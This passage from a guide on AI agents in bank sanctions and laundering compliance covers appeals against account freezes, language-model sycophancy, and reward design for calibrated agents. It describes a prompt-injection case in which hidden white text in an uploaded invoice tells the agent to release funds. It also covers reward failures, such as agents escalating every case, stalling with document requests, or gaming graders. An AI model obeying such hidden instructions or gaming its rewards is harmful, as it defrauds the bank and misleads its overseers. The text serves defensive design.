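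The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguards

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a full hearing before a state cut off welfare. In Eldridge's case, it reasoned that losing disability benefits would probably hurt less, because only welfare depends on financial need. Disability decisions also depended mostly on doctors' reports, which a claimant could answer in writing, and a hearing for everyone would have been expensive. Eldridge could see the agency's evidence and reasons, and later have a full hearing, with back pay if he won.

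The same factors favour more protection before the bank freezes an account based on a name match. The customer loses access to all their money, much like someone whose welfare stops. About 97% of customers in the shop owner's position are innocent, and asking for one more document takes little effort. A live hearing would add little to an identity check, which documents can usually settle. A phone conversation could help more when the bank suspects laundering and the customer has to explain an unusual business.

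A bank can put rough numbers on this comparison. If a second review costs 60 euros and a wrong freeze does 2,000 euros of harm, second reviews are worthwhile if they prevent more than three wrong freezes per 100 cases. The Court used no such formula. It let Eldridge sue early partly because he had a plausible claim that losing his benefits would harm him in ways that back pay could not repair.

### Challenging the list itself

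The *Kadi* cases show that a person needs to know the basis for a sanctions listing to challenge it. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorism list, and the EU froze his funds. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze. According to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*, the authorities had told him nothing about the basis for the listing, so he could not defend himself. The court left the freeze in place for three months to give the EU time to correct its procedure.

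The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons, and the European Commission kept Kadi on the EU list without seeing any other evidence. In 2013 the court ruled in his favour again. *Commission v. Kadi*, a summary of the judgment, explains that most of the reasons were now specific enough for him to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

The 2013 judgment, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, requires the authority to disclose its reasons, let the person respond, and examine the response "carefully and impartially". If the person goes to court, the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to prove them false.

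The court also dealt with secret evidence, which banks have as well. Judges may see all of it. If there is a good reason for secrecy, they can consider giving the person a summary, and they must decide whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person couldn't answer it. A bank could hear appeals the same way. The reviewer would see everything, including material that the tipping-off rules keep from the customer, and would be wary of an accusation the customer never had a chance to rebut.

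Since 2009 the UN has also had an Ombudsperson for people on its list of ISIL and Al-Qaida suspects. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, interviews the person and reports to the committee that controls the list. Kadi got off the UN list this way in October 2012, nine months before the court's final judgment. By September 2024 the committee had granted 71 of the 102 removal requests that had gone through the full process, or 70%, according to the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024).

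That rate doesn't mean that 70% of listings were mistakes, because the office had accepted only 111 petitions, and a person who has since left a terrorist group can be removed even if the original listing was right. The Ombudsperson suspects that few people apply because few know the office exists. The office depends on governments to cooperate, and in the two cases completed during the six months before the report, seven countries never replied to its requests. Kadi's lawyers argued that the process was no substitute for a court, because the Ombudsperson can't compel governments to act and a committee member can refer a recommended removal to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

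### Which complaints a bank can decide

Constitutional due process binds governments. A private bank's duties come from statutes, its contract with the customer and its regulators, so *Mathews* and *Kadi* are models for its appeals rather than binding rules. EU payment law, for example, gives a bank 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment, or 35 in exceptional cases. The GDPR lets people contest a significant decision made by a machine alone and ask for a human to intervene. From July 2027, the anti-money-laundering regulation will add the right, described in the previous section, to challenge automated decisions.

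Customers who object to a restriction may be making any of three complaints, and each needs a different route.

| Complaint | Who can decide it | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not that person" | The bank | Identity documents and details from the list entry |
| "The suspicion is wrong" | The bank, for restrictions it chose to impose | Invoices, contracts or an explanation of the payments |
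| "The listing itself is wrong" | The authority that made the list, or a court | Evidence about the reasons for the listing |

A bank must keep a listed customer's funds frozen even if it agrees that the listing is unjust. Its agent should tell the customer which list and entry apply, explain where to apply for removal, and help the customer request official permission to pay for essentials. If the listing ends, the bank should update its records at once. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* announces a removal in June 2025, after which the UN asset freeze no longer applied. The bank must also check other lists, because the American government may still list someone the UN has removed.

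For suspected crime, the bank can lift its own restriction but not one that a court or the police have ordered.

If it isn't clear which complaint the customer is making, the agent should ask. "This is a mistake, I'm not a terrorist" could mean any of the three complaints. The agent also has to know who imposed the restriction. The CFPB found that Bank of America's call-centre staff told some cardholders that the state benefits agency had frozen their accounts, when the bank had done it.

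### The shop owner's appeal

Suppose the shop owner's passport and the list entry show the same birthplace, a large city. On Tuesday at 11:00 a senior reviewer decides that this is enough and freezes the whole account. The shop's wages are due on Friday.

The reviewer has overestimated the evidence. If a matching birthplace is ten times as likely for the listed person as for an innocent namesake, it raises the probability of a true match from 2.8% to about 22%. That is well below the proposed standard for a freeze, which requires a true match to be more likely than not. The bank could correct this error with the steps proposed below.

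The owner complains at 14:00 through the app. The agent records the complaint, confirms that it is about identity and gives the owner a reference number and a date for the decision. Customers should also be able to complain by phone, by post or in a branch. Bank of America took reports of stolen benefits only by phone, and in May and June 2020 callers waited nearly two hours on average to reach the team that could accept a report. Thai police did better during the 2025 freezes. The Nation Thailand's *Cyber police to revise account freezing criteria following social outcry* (2025) lists two direct numbers for unlocking accounts and an option for urgent help on the national scam hotline.

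Next, someone has to decide whether the customer can safely wait. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) describes a couple in Oxfordshire who risked missing the completion date for a house purchase because the digital bank Revolut had suspended an account holding their £37,000 deposit. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, and Revolut called it a "routine security review". *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, had about $50,000 in a Bank of America account when the bank closed it. Eighteen months later, Horn was suing and still trying to get the money back. Horn says the freeze almost ruined the business. Neither article establishes whether the bank had good grounds, but someone can decide on urgent payments before that question is settled.

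At 16:00 a duty reviewer allows the shop to pay its three regular employees on Friday, into accounts it has paid before. Other large transfers stay blocked. Allowing the wage payments carries some legal risk, so the bank's lawyers should set the limits in advance. If the bank had confirmed the match, it would first need the national authority's permission to allow them.

On Wednesday a reviewer who had no part in the freeze examines the list entry, the customer's records and the complaint, and writes down a provisional view before reading the earlier decision. The new reviewer notices that the list entry names the listed person's father, but the bank has no record of the owner's father. The senior reviewer had overlooked this.

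The reviewer asks for the owner's birth certificate, which names a different father. Because a certificate can be forged, the reviewer asks the issuing registry to confirm it, using contact details the bank found itself. If an innocent person is 200 times as likely as the listed person to have a certificate that passes this check, the probability of a match falls from 22% to about 0.14%. This is below the 0.2% threshold from the earlier example, so the bank can release the money. As in *Kadi*, the owner did not have to prove a negative without help, because the bank worked out which fact was missing and did part of the checking.

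Appeals also need a deadline, and American law on unauthorised card payments is a useful model. A bank that needs more than the usual ten business days can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for some payments, but only if it provisionally refunds the customer, so that the customer has the money while the bank investigates. For account restrictions, the bank could aim to decide urgent requests on the same day and identity complaints within three working days. It could take longer over suspected laundering if the customer can still use the money that isn't in question. As with holds, an unresolved sanctions match should go to a more senior person when the deadline passes.

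A person with the authority to lift the freeze makes the final decision. The bank then tells the owner what changed the result. If the appeal fails, the bank's letter should instead explain which points remain unresolved, what further evidence could help and how to reach the ombudsman, as far as the secrecy rules allow.

On Thursday the bank releases the 4,200 euros, lifts the freeze, refunds its own fees and pays the late charge on a supplier's bill. Compensation should cover knock-on losses like the late charge, as it did under the CFPB's order against Bank of America. The order also barred that bank from making anyone give up legal rights in exchange for the money.

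The bank must also correct any record it has shared. Members of Cifas, the British fraud-prevention body, can put a marker against someone they believe has committed fraud. The marker usually stays for six years and can lead other banks to turn the person away, even after the first bank unfreezes the account. The shop owner's case was only a name match and should never have produced a marker. If a bank overturns a fraud decision that led to a marker, it should have the marker deleted and confirm this to the customer in writing.

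Finally, the bank adds the owner to its false hit list so that the same alert doesn't recur, and records the father's name as the reason.

If the appeal reveals a fault that affected other customers, the bank should find and repay them too. Bank of America's filter took back refunds from cardholders, and until at least December 2021 the bank restored them only to those who asked.

### Why a human should decide

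EU law gives some users of online platforms clearer protection against automated appeal decisions than it gives bank customers. Under the Digital Services Act, most online platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone and must have qualified staff supervise the decisions. A separate directive gives people who find work through apps, such as delivery couriers, a right to human review that includes an explanation (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025, *The Right to Explanation*). The platform must reply within two weeks, and only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

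Neither law covers a bank's decision to freeze a customer's account. A courier locked out of a delivery app may therefore have a clearer right to a human reviewer than the shop owner, who would have to show under the GDPR that a machine alone had made a significant decision. Banks could voluntarily adopt the platform standard, which allows an agent to sort complaints, request documents and draft replies.

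A human signature is not enough because, as discussed earlier, reviewers may approve whatever a system recommends. But requiring a human also guards against language models responding badly when challenged.

### Giving in without new evidence

Both guilty and innocent customers will say the bank is wrong, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A good reviewer changes the decision only because of a new fact or a mistake in the original reasoning. Language models often change their answers without either. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of models' answers. When users asserted something false, the models reversed 13 to 27.5% of their correct judgements.

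A claim doesn't have to sound impressive to sway a model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that process images as well as text, and found that bare statements swayed them more than claims that cited authority or other people's opinions. Under repeated pressure, bare statements led the models to go along with the user about 52% of the time.

Reconsidering can also correct mistakes. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models on multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, was limited to replies of about 70 words, its accuracy hardly changed. When it could write up to about 750 words, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. *Not One Belief* (2026) found no such benefit on short factual questions, where challenges turned correct answers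 into wrong ones without correcting wrong ones. The results may differ because Lee's models had room to reason, or because the questions were of a different kind.

Lee gives a rule for when a challenge helps overall. If *a* is the share of answers that were right to begin with, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

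(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

A challenge therefore improves accuracy only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. Bank of America overturned about 56% of the rejections that Californian cardholders appealed, so about 44% stood. An agent with Qwen's rates that automatically reconsidered such decisions would raise accuracy by about 18 points. At a bank where 90% of restrictions were right, the same agent would lower accuracy by about eight points. Rates from quiz questions won't carry over exactly to compliance cases, but the calculation shows that an agent that reconsiders readily can be useful at one bank and harmful at another.

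Telling the model to stand firm may not help. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and in short replies this had no measurable effect. It would be more reliable to have software reject any changed recommendation that doesn't cite a new document or identify a specific error. The bank can also run the same appeal twice, once worded politely and once with angry insistence, and check that the results match.

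Such tests have to distinguish between giving in and being persuaded. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an existing test, SycEval, for counting every change between right and wrong answers as sycophancy, even when a model corrects itself after a valid challenge. An agent trained to score well on that measure could learn to ignore valid evidence in an appeal, such as a genuine birth certificate.

### Forged documents and hidden instructions

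SycEval's strongest challenge adds an invented citation to the user's argument. A criminal could do the same in an appeal with a false invoice or an edited passport. None of these studies tested forged identity documents, so they don't show how often a model would accept one. The agent should treat an uploaded document as a claim to check with whoever issued it, as the reviewer did with the owner's birth certificate.

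A file can also contain instructions aimed at the agent. A customer could add white text to an invoice's white background, telling the agent that the bank has already verified the account and should release the funds. A person wouldn't see this text, but a language model that reads the file's text would, and may not reliably distinguish it from the bank's instructions. In 2025 journalists found research papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to write only favourable reviews.

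Filters catch some of these instructions but can't be relied on to catch them all. The bank can limit the damage by having a separate model read each file and return only specific fields, such as a name, a date and an amount. That model would have no power to release money, and the agent handling the appeal would never see the rest of the text. A forged amount would still get through, so the bank would need to check the fields too.

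### Whether a model may review its own decision

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation is likely to miss its mistakes. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models, which on average failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. A model can also reject its own correct answers, as one did with 35% of them in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026). That model needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family.

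There is only weak evidence that starting a new conversation solves this, even though the model no longer sees its earlier reasoning. Song first reported a clear benefit, but found only a small and statistically insignificant one after excluding a set of records of doubtful origin.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) then compared reviewers on 30 pieces of software code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the original model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its difference from the original. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original.

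Even a different model can copy the decision it is supposed to check. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 783 of 1,000 mathematics problems alone, but only 743 when it reviewed another model's answers. The other model had gotten 254 of those 783 wrong, and seeing its wrong answers led Qwen3-8B to get 97 of those problems wrong too.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) supports hiding the original decision from AI reviewers as well as human ones. It asked models to find errors in other models' reasoning. They pinpointed the error most often, 41.8% of the time, when they gave a verdict before seeing the correct answer and could then revise that verdict. After seeing the answer, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong solutions they had initially passed. But the models knew that the answer they saw was correct, and a bank's original decision may not be.

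Each appeal should also get its own conversation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI system that judged reviewers' comments on scientific papers. The system decided that one reviewer had read the wrong paper, then dismissed that reviewer's later comments for the same reason, including some about the right paper. An agent that has concluded that a customer's first document is fake could likewise dismiss the next five as fake.

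The model that recommended a freeze could therefore help organise the appeal file, but its assessment should not count as the independent review. A bank that wants an AI assessment should get it from a different model that is at least as capable as the first, and withhold the original result until that model has given its own. Most of these experiments used mathematics, code or quiz questions, and many used small models. Nobody has run the comparison on real compliance appeals.

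### How often appeals succeed

| Appeals | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Bank of America's rejected Californian card claims | about 56% of 27,000 |
| Suspended Thai accounts that officials reviewed on 14 September 2025 | about 11% of just over 100 |
| British ombudsman, closed or refused accounts, 2023/24 | 36% |
| British ombudsman, all financial complaints, 2025/26 | 30% |
| UN Ombudsperson, requests decided by September 2024 | 70% of 102 |

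These rates depend on who appeals and on what the reviewer counts as a mistake, so they don't measure how often the original decisions were wrong. People can go to the British ombudsman only after complaining to the bank, which may already have corrected its clearest errors. The ombudsman can also find that a bank was entitled to close an account but handled the closure badly.

The overall British rate fell from 34% in 2024/25 (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*) to 28% in the service's figures for January to March 2026. The mix of cases affects the rate heavily. Current accounts drew the most complaints in that quarter, 8,600 out of 53,100. Radmore, in *FOS publishes latest complaints figures*, reports that half of current-account complaints concerned fraud and scams. These probably include many from scam victims seeking refunds,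 as well as some from customers whom a bank wrongly suspected. None of these figures counts fraud markers separately, so they don't show how often the ombudsman has one removed.

An ombudsman is also too slow for someone whose rent is due. The British service resolved almost half of its cases within three months in 2025/26, up from 42% a year earlier. In South Africa, Moonstone's *Banking complaints surge as fraudsters follow customers online* reports an average of 56 working days for banking complaints in 2025. In the earlier example, within five days a hold could do as much harm as a wrong freeze.

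## Training the agent to be calibrated and fair in procedure

A bank can train an agent by rewarding good decisions, but it rarely knows which of its past decisions were good. It can partly compensate by also rewarding the agent for admitting doubt and for following a fair procedure, which a grader can judge without knowing whether the customer was guilty. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from quizzes, puzzles and mathematics. The main exception is learning from reviewers' corrections, which researchers have tested on real name-screening cases.

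### Why past decisions make poor labels

Training needs labels, which are the answers that count as correct. The bank's own past decisions are an obvious but unreliable source, because neither a suspicious activity report nor a cleared alert proves whether the customer committed a crime. Closing an account also stops its payments, so the bank never learns what the customer would have done.

This is called the selective-label problem, because the bank learns the truth only about cases that someone chose to investigate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 laundering alerts are real. Reviewers investigate 200 alerts and find 60 real cases. They clear the other 800 after a quick look, including 40 real cases. The bank's records now list 60 real cases and 940 innocent ones. An agent that copied the reviewers would score 100% against these records while missing 40% of the real cases. An agent that also caught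 one of the 40 missed cases would score lower.

The error can also sustain itself. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed cases were among 300 alerts about one type of business that reviewers always clear. The records contain no real cases from that group, although the true rate is 10%. An agent trained on these records would clear every such alert, nobody would investigate, and next year's records would again contain none. The opposite error can sustain itself too. If training counts every account closure as a real case, each closure makes further closures more likely.

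*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* labels a transfer as suspicious if it was part of a suspicious activity report, then labels the accounts at both ends as suspicious that day. A food stall that sold lunch to a money mule would get the same label as the mule if the payment was part of the report. One version of the model also measures how close each account is to accounts already labelled suspicious. Adding this measure improved detection by 13.4 percentage points, but some of the gain may come from the labels, which also spread suspicion between connected accounts.

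*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), which looks for money laundering in insurance claims, acknowledges that its labels were internal conclusions from limited investigations, made without the customer's side or regular feedback from the authorities. Public court records showed no prosecution for laundering in any of the reported cases.

The bank can partly correct this problem by fully investigating a random sample of the alerts it clears. If it investigated 100 of the 800, it would find about five real cases. Each sampled alert represents eight cleared ones, so the bank would estimate 40 misses. That estimate is rough, since five cases in a sample of 100 are consistent with about 13 to 90 misses. The bank should also label uninvestigated cases "unknown" instead of "innocent", and leave them out of any reward for correct answers.

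Sanctions alerts have better labels, because a passport or a registry can often confirm someone's identity. But true matches are so rare that a bank would probably need synthetic ones to train the agent.

### Rewarding the agent for referring doubtful cases

If a wrong answer and a referral both earn nothing, an agent may as well guess. An abstention reward removes this incentive. A correct decision earns 1, a referral to a human earns 0, and a wrong decision loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence the bank requires. If the agent has a probability *q* of being right, deciding earns on average

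*q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *q* is above *t*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this penalty for tests of language models, with the required confidence stated in the instructions. An error costs 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

A bank would need separate penalties for wrong clearances and wrong freezes. In the shop owner's case, where a miss was 500 times as harmful as a wrong freeze, a wrong clearance would lose the agent 500 points, so clearing would raise its expected score only if it was more than 99.8% confident that clearing was correct. A 1-point penalty for wrongly recommending a freeze would set the threshold for that recommendation at 50%, in line with the "more likely than not" test proposed earlier.

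Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of the questions wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success with stated penalties when models could reason at length, so the result probably depends on the model and the task.

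Training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, and a penalty of 1 cut its wrong answers from about 15% to under 2%. They also trained models on short medical exam questions, then tested them on long patient descriptions, a format not used in training.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | New questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
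| 0 | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 85.7% |

The model stayed cautious on the new questions, but it answered very few of them. With a penalty of 5, it answered about one in eighteen. With a penalty of 10, it answered almost none, because answering under that penalty requires 91% confidence and none of the medical models was ever that accurate. A penalty of 500 would probably teach a screening agent to escalate everything unless the agent was already extremely accurate.

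A bank might prefer a single agent that can be given a different confidence threshold for each kind of alert. Early attempts at this largely failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to how the training method adjusts rewards. The method samples several answers to the same question, then subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. If half the answers are wrong and half are referrals, the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 99, so the model can't learn how bad an error is.

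To fix this, they stopped dividing by the spread. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for strict targets. By the end, a correct answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong one lost *t*, which leaves the threshold at *t*.

As the required confidence rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On competition mathematics, which resembled some of its training problems, its average shortfall from the target was 9 points, compared with 26 for ordinary training. On obscure facts there was almost no gain, with a shortfall of 38 points compared with 39. The training also stopped at a target of 90%, far below what sanctions screening needs.

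Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also left out the division and found no consistent gain from their changes to the reward training, though they used only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 in the other study. They got better results from a separate checker trained to predict whether the original model's answer was right. The checker released answers to 30.9% of trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler confidence filter released answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%.

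On a second set of questions, the checker still scored better than the filter on average but worse than a system that never answered. At a confidence threshold of 85%, about a third of the answers it released were wrong. The researchers had fitted its probabilities using only the first set, so a bank that adds a new sanctions list or script should refit such a checker before relying on it.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

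A calibration reward scores the agent's stated probability as well as its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the answer's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong.

Under this reward, a model can't gain by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Such an answer scores 0, while a model that has a true chance *p* of being right and reports *p* as its confidence scores *p*² on average, so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher average score. A logarithmic penalty, another common choice, lacks this property. With that penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would score −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score higher.

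Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. Ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The calibration reward cut this gap to 3 points, and accuracy was almost unchanged (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training).

Some of the improvement carried over to six other sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points with the calibration reward, 46 with ordinary training and 40 before any training. But the calibrated model's gap on these questions was still seven times as large as on the task it was trained on.

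Even a gap of 3 percentage points would be too large for sanctions alerts, where the decision may depend on whether a match has a 2.8% or a 0.2% chance of being real. If the true chance is 2.8% and the agent says 0.2%, its reward falls by only 0.0007 on average. When He, He and colleagues trained a model with this reward, it gave confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so it could not have expressed either figure.

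One remedy is to train the agent on a set in which half the alerts are real. Evidence that would give the shop owner a 2.8% chance of being the listed person at the invented bank gives a 97% chance in this set, and evidence that would give 0.2% gives 68%. Confusing the two now loses the agent about 0.08 points, more than 100 times as much as before. In live use, software would divide the agent's odds by 1,053 to account for the bank's much lower share of real alerts, turning 97% (odds of 30 to 1) back into 2.8%. This works only if the training cases resemble live ones, and no published compliance study appears to have combined it with a calibration reward.

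### How the rewards can go wrong

An agent that faces a large penalty for errors and none for referrals can escalate everything. When Mohamadi and colleagues set an error penalty of 10 on mathematics problems, the model declined about a third of them, although a model trained without a penalty could solve 75% of those it declined. The remedy is to penalize each escalation too. With an error penalty of 99, an escalation penalty of 4 lowers the required confidence from 99% to 95%. That is a big change, so the bank should base the escalation penalty on what a review costs and not raise it just to shorten the queue.

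DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set the confidence an agent needs to decide a case without review at 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error, so a 20-euro review and a 2,000-euro error give 99%. Shaikh also allows for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers are right 97% of the time and an escalation costs 1% as much as an error, the agent should escalate only below about 96% confidence, or slightly higher if finishing the case itself would take much more work. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies similar accounting to content moderation, counting a human review as wasted if the model was already right. The bank should not penalize the agent for escalations that law or policy requires, such as those for a proposed freeze.

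If training penalizes escalations but not questions to the customer, the agent can avoid both the penalty and the risk of an error by asking for one document after another. Training should therefore also penalize the agent for every day a customer's money is on hold. If harm grows with the square of time, as in the earlier example, the penalty for the first day would be 5% of the penalty for a wrong freeze, and the penalty for the fifth day alone would be 45%. Software could also reject any request that doesn't name a missing fact, or that asks for a fact the customer has already proved.

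The daily penalty for delay must continue after the agent escalates a case. Otherwise the agent could stop the penalty by passing the case to a reviewer while the customer kept waiting. Penalizing delay also encourages hasty clearances, so the penalty for a miss has to stay large enough to outweigh a few days of delay penalties.

If the agent is rewarded for agreeing with reviewers, it will learn their habits. Suppose reviewers escalate 30% of alerts about customers with Arabic names and 15% of equally strong alerts about everyone else. An agent that copied this pattern would score better than one that treated the two groups alike. The bank should reward correctness only where a document, a registry or an independent investigation has established the facts. If two reviewers working separately disagree, the bank should treat the answer as unsettled.

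### Training the procedure itself

Fair and unfair procedures can both lead to right or wrong results. An agent that froze the accounts of 36 people in the shop owner's position would be right about one of them, and a reward based only on results would reinforce that freeze. Grading the procedure avoids this, and the bank can do it even for cases whose true answer it will never know. Except for the evidence tests at the end, the methods below are proposals for compliance work.

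The bank could start with a written policy. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the improved versions. A screening agent's principles could include "ask the customer only for facts the bank doesn't already have" and "change a recommendation on appeal only for a new fact or a specific mistake". They need to be this concrete because "be fair" doesn't specify what the agent should do when a birthplace is missing.

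Graders can then score transcripts of whole cases, including every search, message and recommendation. For the shop owner, a scoring guide might look like this.

| Step | Earns credit | Earns none |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Requests a passport because the birthplace is missing | Requests a utility bill, which can't settle the match |
| Acting | Holds one payment while waiting | Recommends a freeze based on a name and a birth year |
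| Handing over | Names the missing fact and the wages due on Friday | Says that the case is complex |
| Explaining | Tells the owner about the name match | Blames a technical fault |
| Hearing an appeal | Changes its view because of a verified birth certificate | Changes its view because the owner is angry |

The handover needs its own score because a model can learn to refer cases without learning to explain why. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 of their models' refusals to answer and found that 59% cited time or effort, as in "this is taking too long", which would not help a reviewer.

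Language models can grade far more transcripts than people can, but the agent may learn to write whatever phrases the grader rewards. Compliance staff should regrade a sample, and software should check anything that doesn't need judgement, such as whether the agent searched the records it cites.

The bank can train the agent to treat customers equally by creating pairs of cases that differ only in the origin of the customer's name, and penalising the agent when its probabilities or actions differ within a pair. This is simple for laundering alerts, where the name should not matter. A shopkeeper called Yusuf Rahman who deposits $9,000 every Friday should get the same treatment as one called Peter Collins who does the same.

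In sanctions screening, the name is part of the evidence, so the bank has to change the list entry along with the customer's name. For example, it could pair "Sergey" against "Sergei" with "Jon" against "John". The two full names should also be about equally common, because a match on a common name is more likely to be a coincidence. The bank has to keep rewarding accuracy, or the agent could satisfy the test by treating everyone equally badly. No published compliance study appears to have trained an agent on such pairs.

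The agent's decision should also follow from its stated assessment. Huyut's Qwen model often described an alert correctly and then cleared it in violation of the policy. Training could therefore withhold credit for any decision that contradicts the agent's findings, even if the decision is right. Software can check for these contradictions wherever the policy specifies which findings allow a clearance.

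Torres and colleagues measured something similar when they removed evidence that a model had cited for its decision on a laundering alert. A language model alone adjusted properly 39% of the time, a model with access to evidence did so 57% of the time, and the full system with built-in checks did so 76% of the time. They used the checks while the system was running, not to train it. A bank could train the agent by rewarding it for passing these checks, but would then need different tests to tell whether it had learned the general habit.

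### Learning from corrections during use

An agent can also improve after launch by saving what reviewers teach it. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 11,846 real name-screening cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service. Experts judged 156 to be true matches.

The system, called ARIA, makes a first judgement and then answers questions about its own reasoning, such as what it has assumed. If its confidence is moderate or low, it asks a compliance expert for the answer, an explanation or the relevant rule. It saves the reply with a date, without changing the underlying language model, and compares the reply with older entries. If two entries conflict, it marks the old one as outdated or asks the expert which is right.

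| Version, using GPT-4o | True matches found, of 156 | Innocent customers wrongly matched, of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| No help from experts | 110 | about 4,050 |
| Asks when unsure, up to 1,000 questions | 136 | about 2,510 |
| ARIA, up to 1,000 questions | 139 | about 2,310 |
| ARIA, no limit (3,121 questions) | 147 | about 1,390 |

Experts' help made a large difference, but ARIA's more elaborate method was only slightly better than simply asking when unsure. With 100 questions, ARIA found 130 matches when experts could explain their reasoning, compared with 124 when they gave only the label.

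The remaining errors are serious because a match usually prevents someone from opening a TikTok Pay account. With 1,000 questions, about 94% of the people ARIA called matches were innocent, so a human would still have to check each match before the company refused anyone. Human experts have a perfect score in the study, which suggests their decisions were the answer key. If so, ARIA would be marked correct when it repeated an expert's mistake.

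When an agent saves reviewers' corrections as rules, one reviewer's hasty mistake may affect thousands of customers. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which turns feedback on customer cases outside compliance into saved rules, offers a useful safeguard. Each rule must state what distinguishes its situation from similar-looking ones, and must replace customers' names and other identifiers with placeholders. But the paper also tells the agent not to add exceptions missing from the correct solution. That instruction would be dangerous in screening, because a single case rarely reveals all the exceptions. A bank could require a second person to approve each new rule, test it on past cases first, and give it an expiry date.

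There are few published results on this kind of learning in compliance systems. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), which drafts suspicious activity reports for investigators to check and complete, leaves adaptive learning to future work.

### What an agent can learn from appeals

Successful appeals are useful training data because they identify decisions that the bank has admitted were wrong, but they are a biased sample of its mistakes, since many wronged customers never appeal. Some don't know that they can, and others lack the time, language skills or documents. Of the roughly 150,000 Californian card claims that Bank of America rejected, only about 27,000 led to an appeal.

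Suppose a bank wrongly restricts 100 customers who speak its language well and 100 who don't. If 60 of the first group appeal but only 10 of the second, and every appeal succeeds, the bank will record six times as many mistakes in the first group. An agent trained on those appeals would become more careful with the customers who were already better at defending themselves. The bank can correct for this only by reviewing a random sample of restrictions that nobody challenged.

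Appeals also leave out missed laundering, because a launderer whose alert the bank cleared has no reason to appeal. If the agent learned only from overturned restrictions, it would restrict less and less, whether or not that was right.

Nor does every overturn show that the first decision was unreasonable. The bank should record the reason before using the case for training.

| Why the bank reversed the decision | What the agent should learn |
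|---|---|
| The reviewer misjudged facts already in the file | To weigh those facts differently |
| The customer supplied a fact the bank could have requested | To ask for that fact before recommending a restriction |
| The customer supplied a fact nobody could have foreseen | Nothing about the original decision |
| The bank gave way to avoid a dispute | Nothing about whether the customer was innocent |

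The agent should learn from the shop owner's successful appeal to give a shared birthplace less weight and to ask for the father's name before recommending a freeze.

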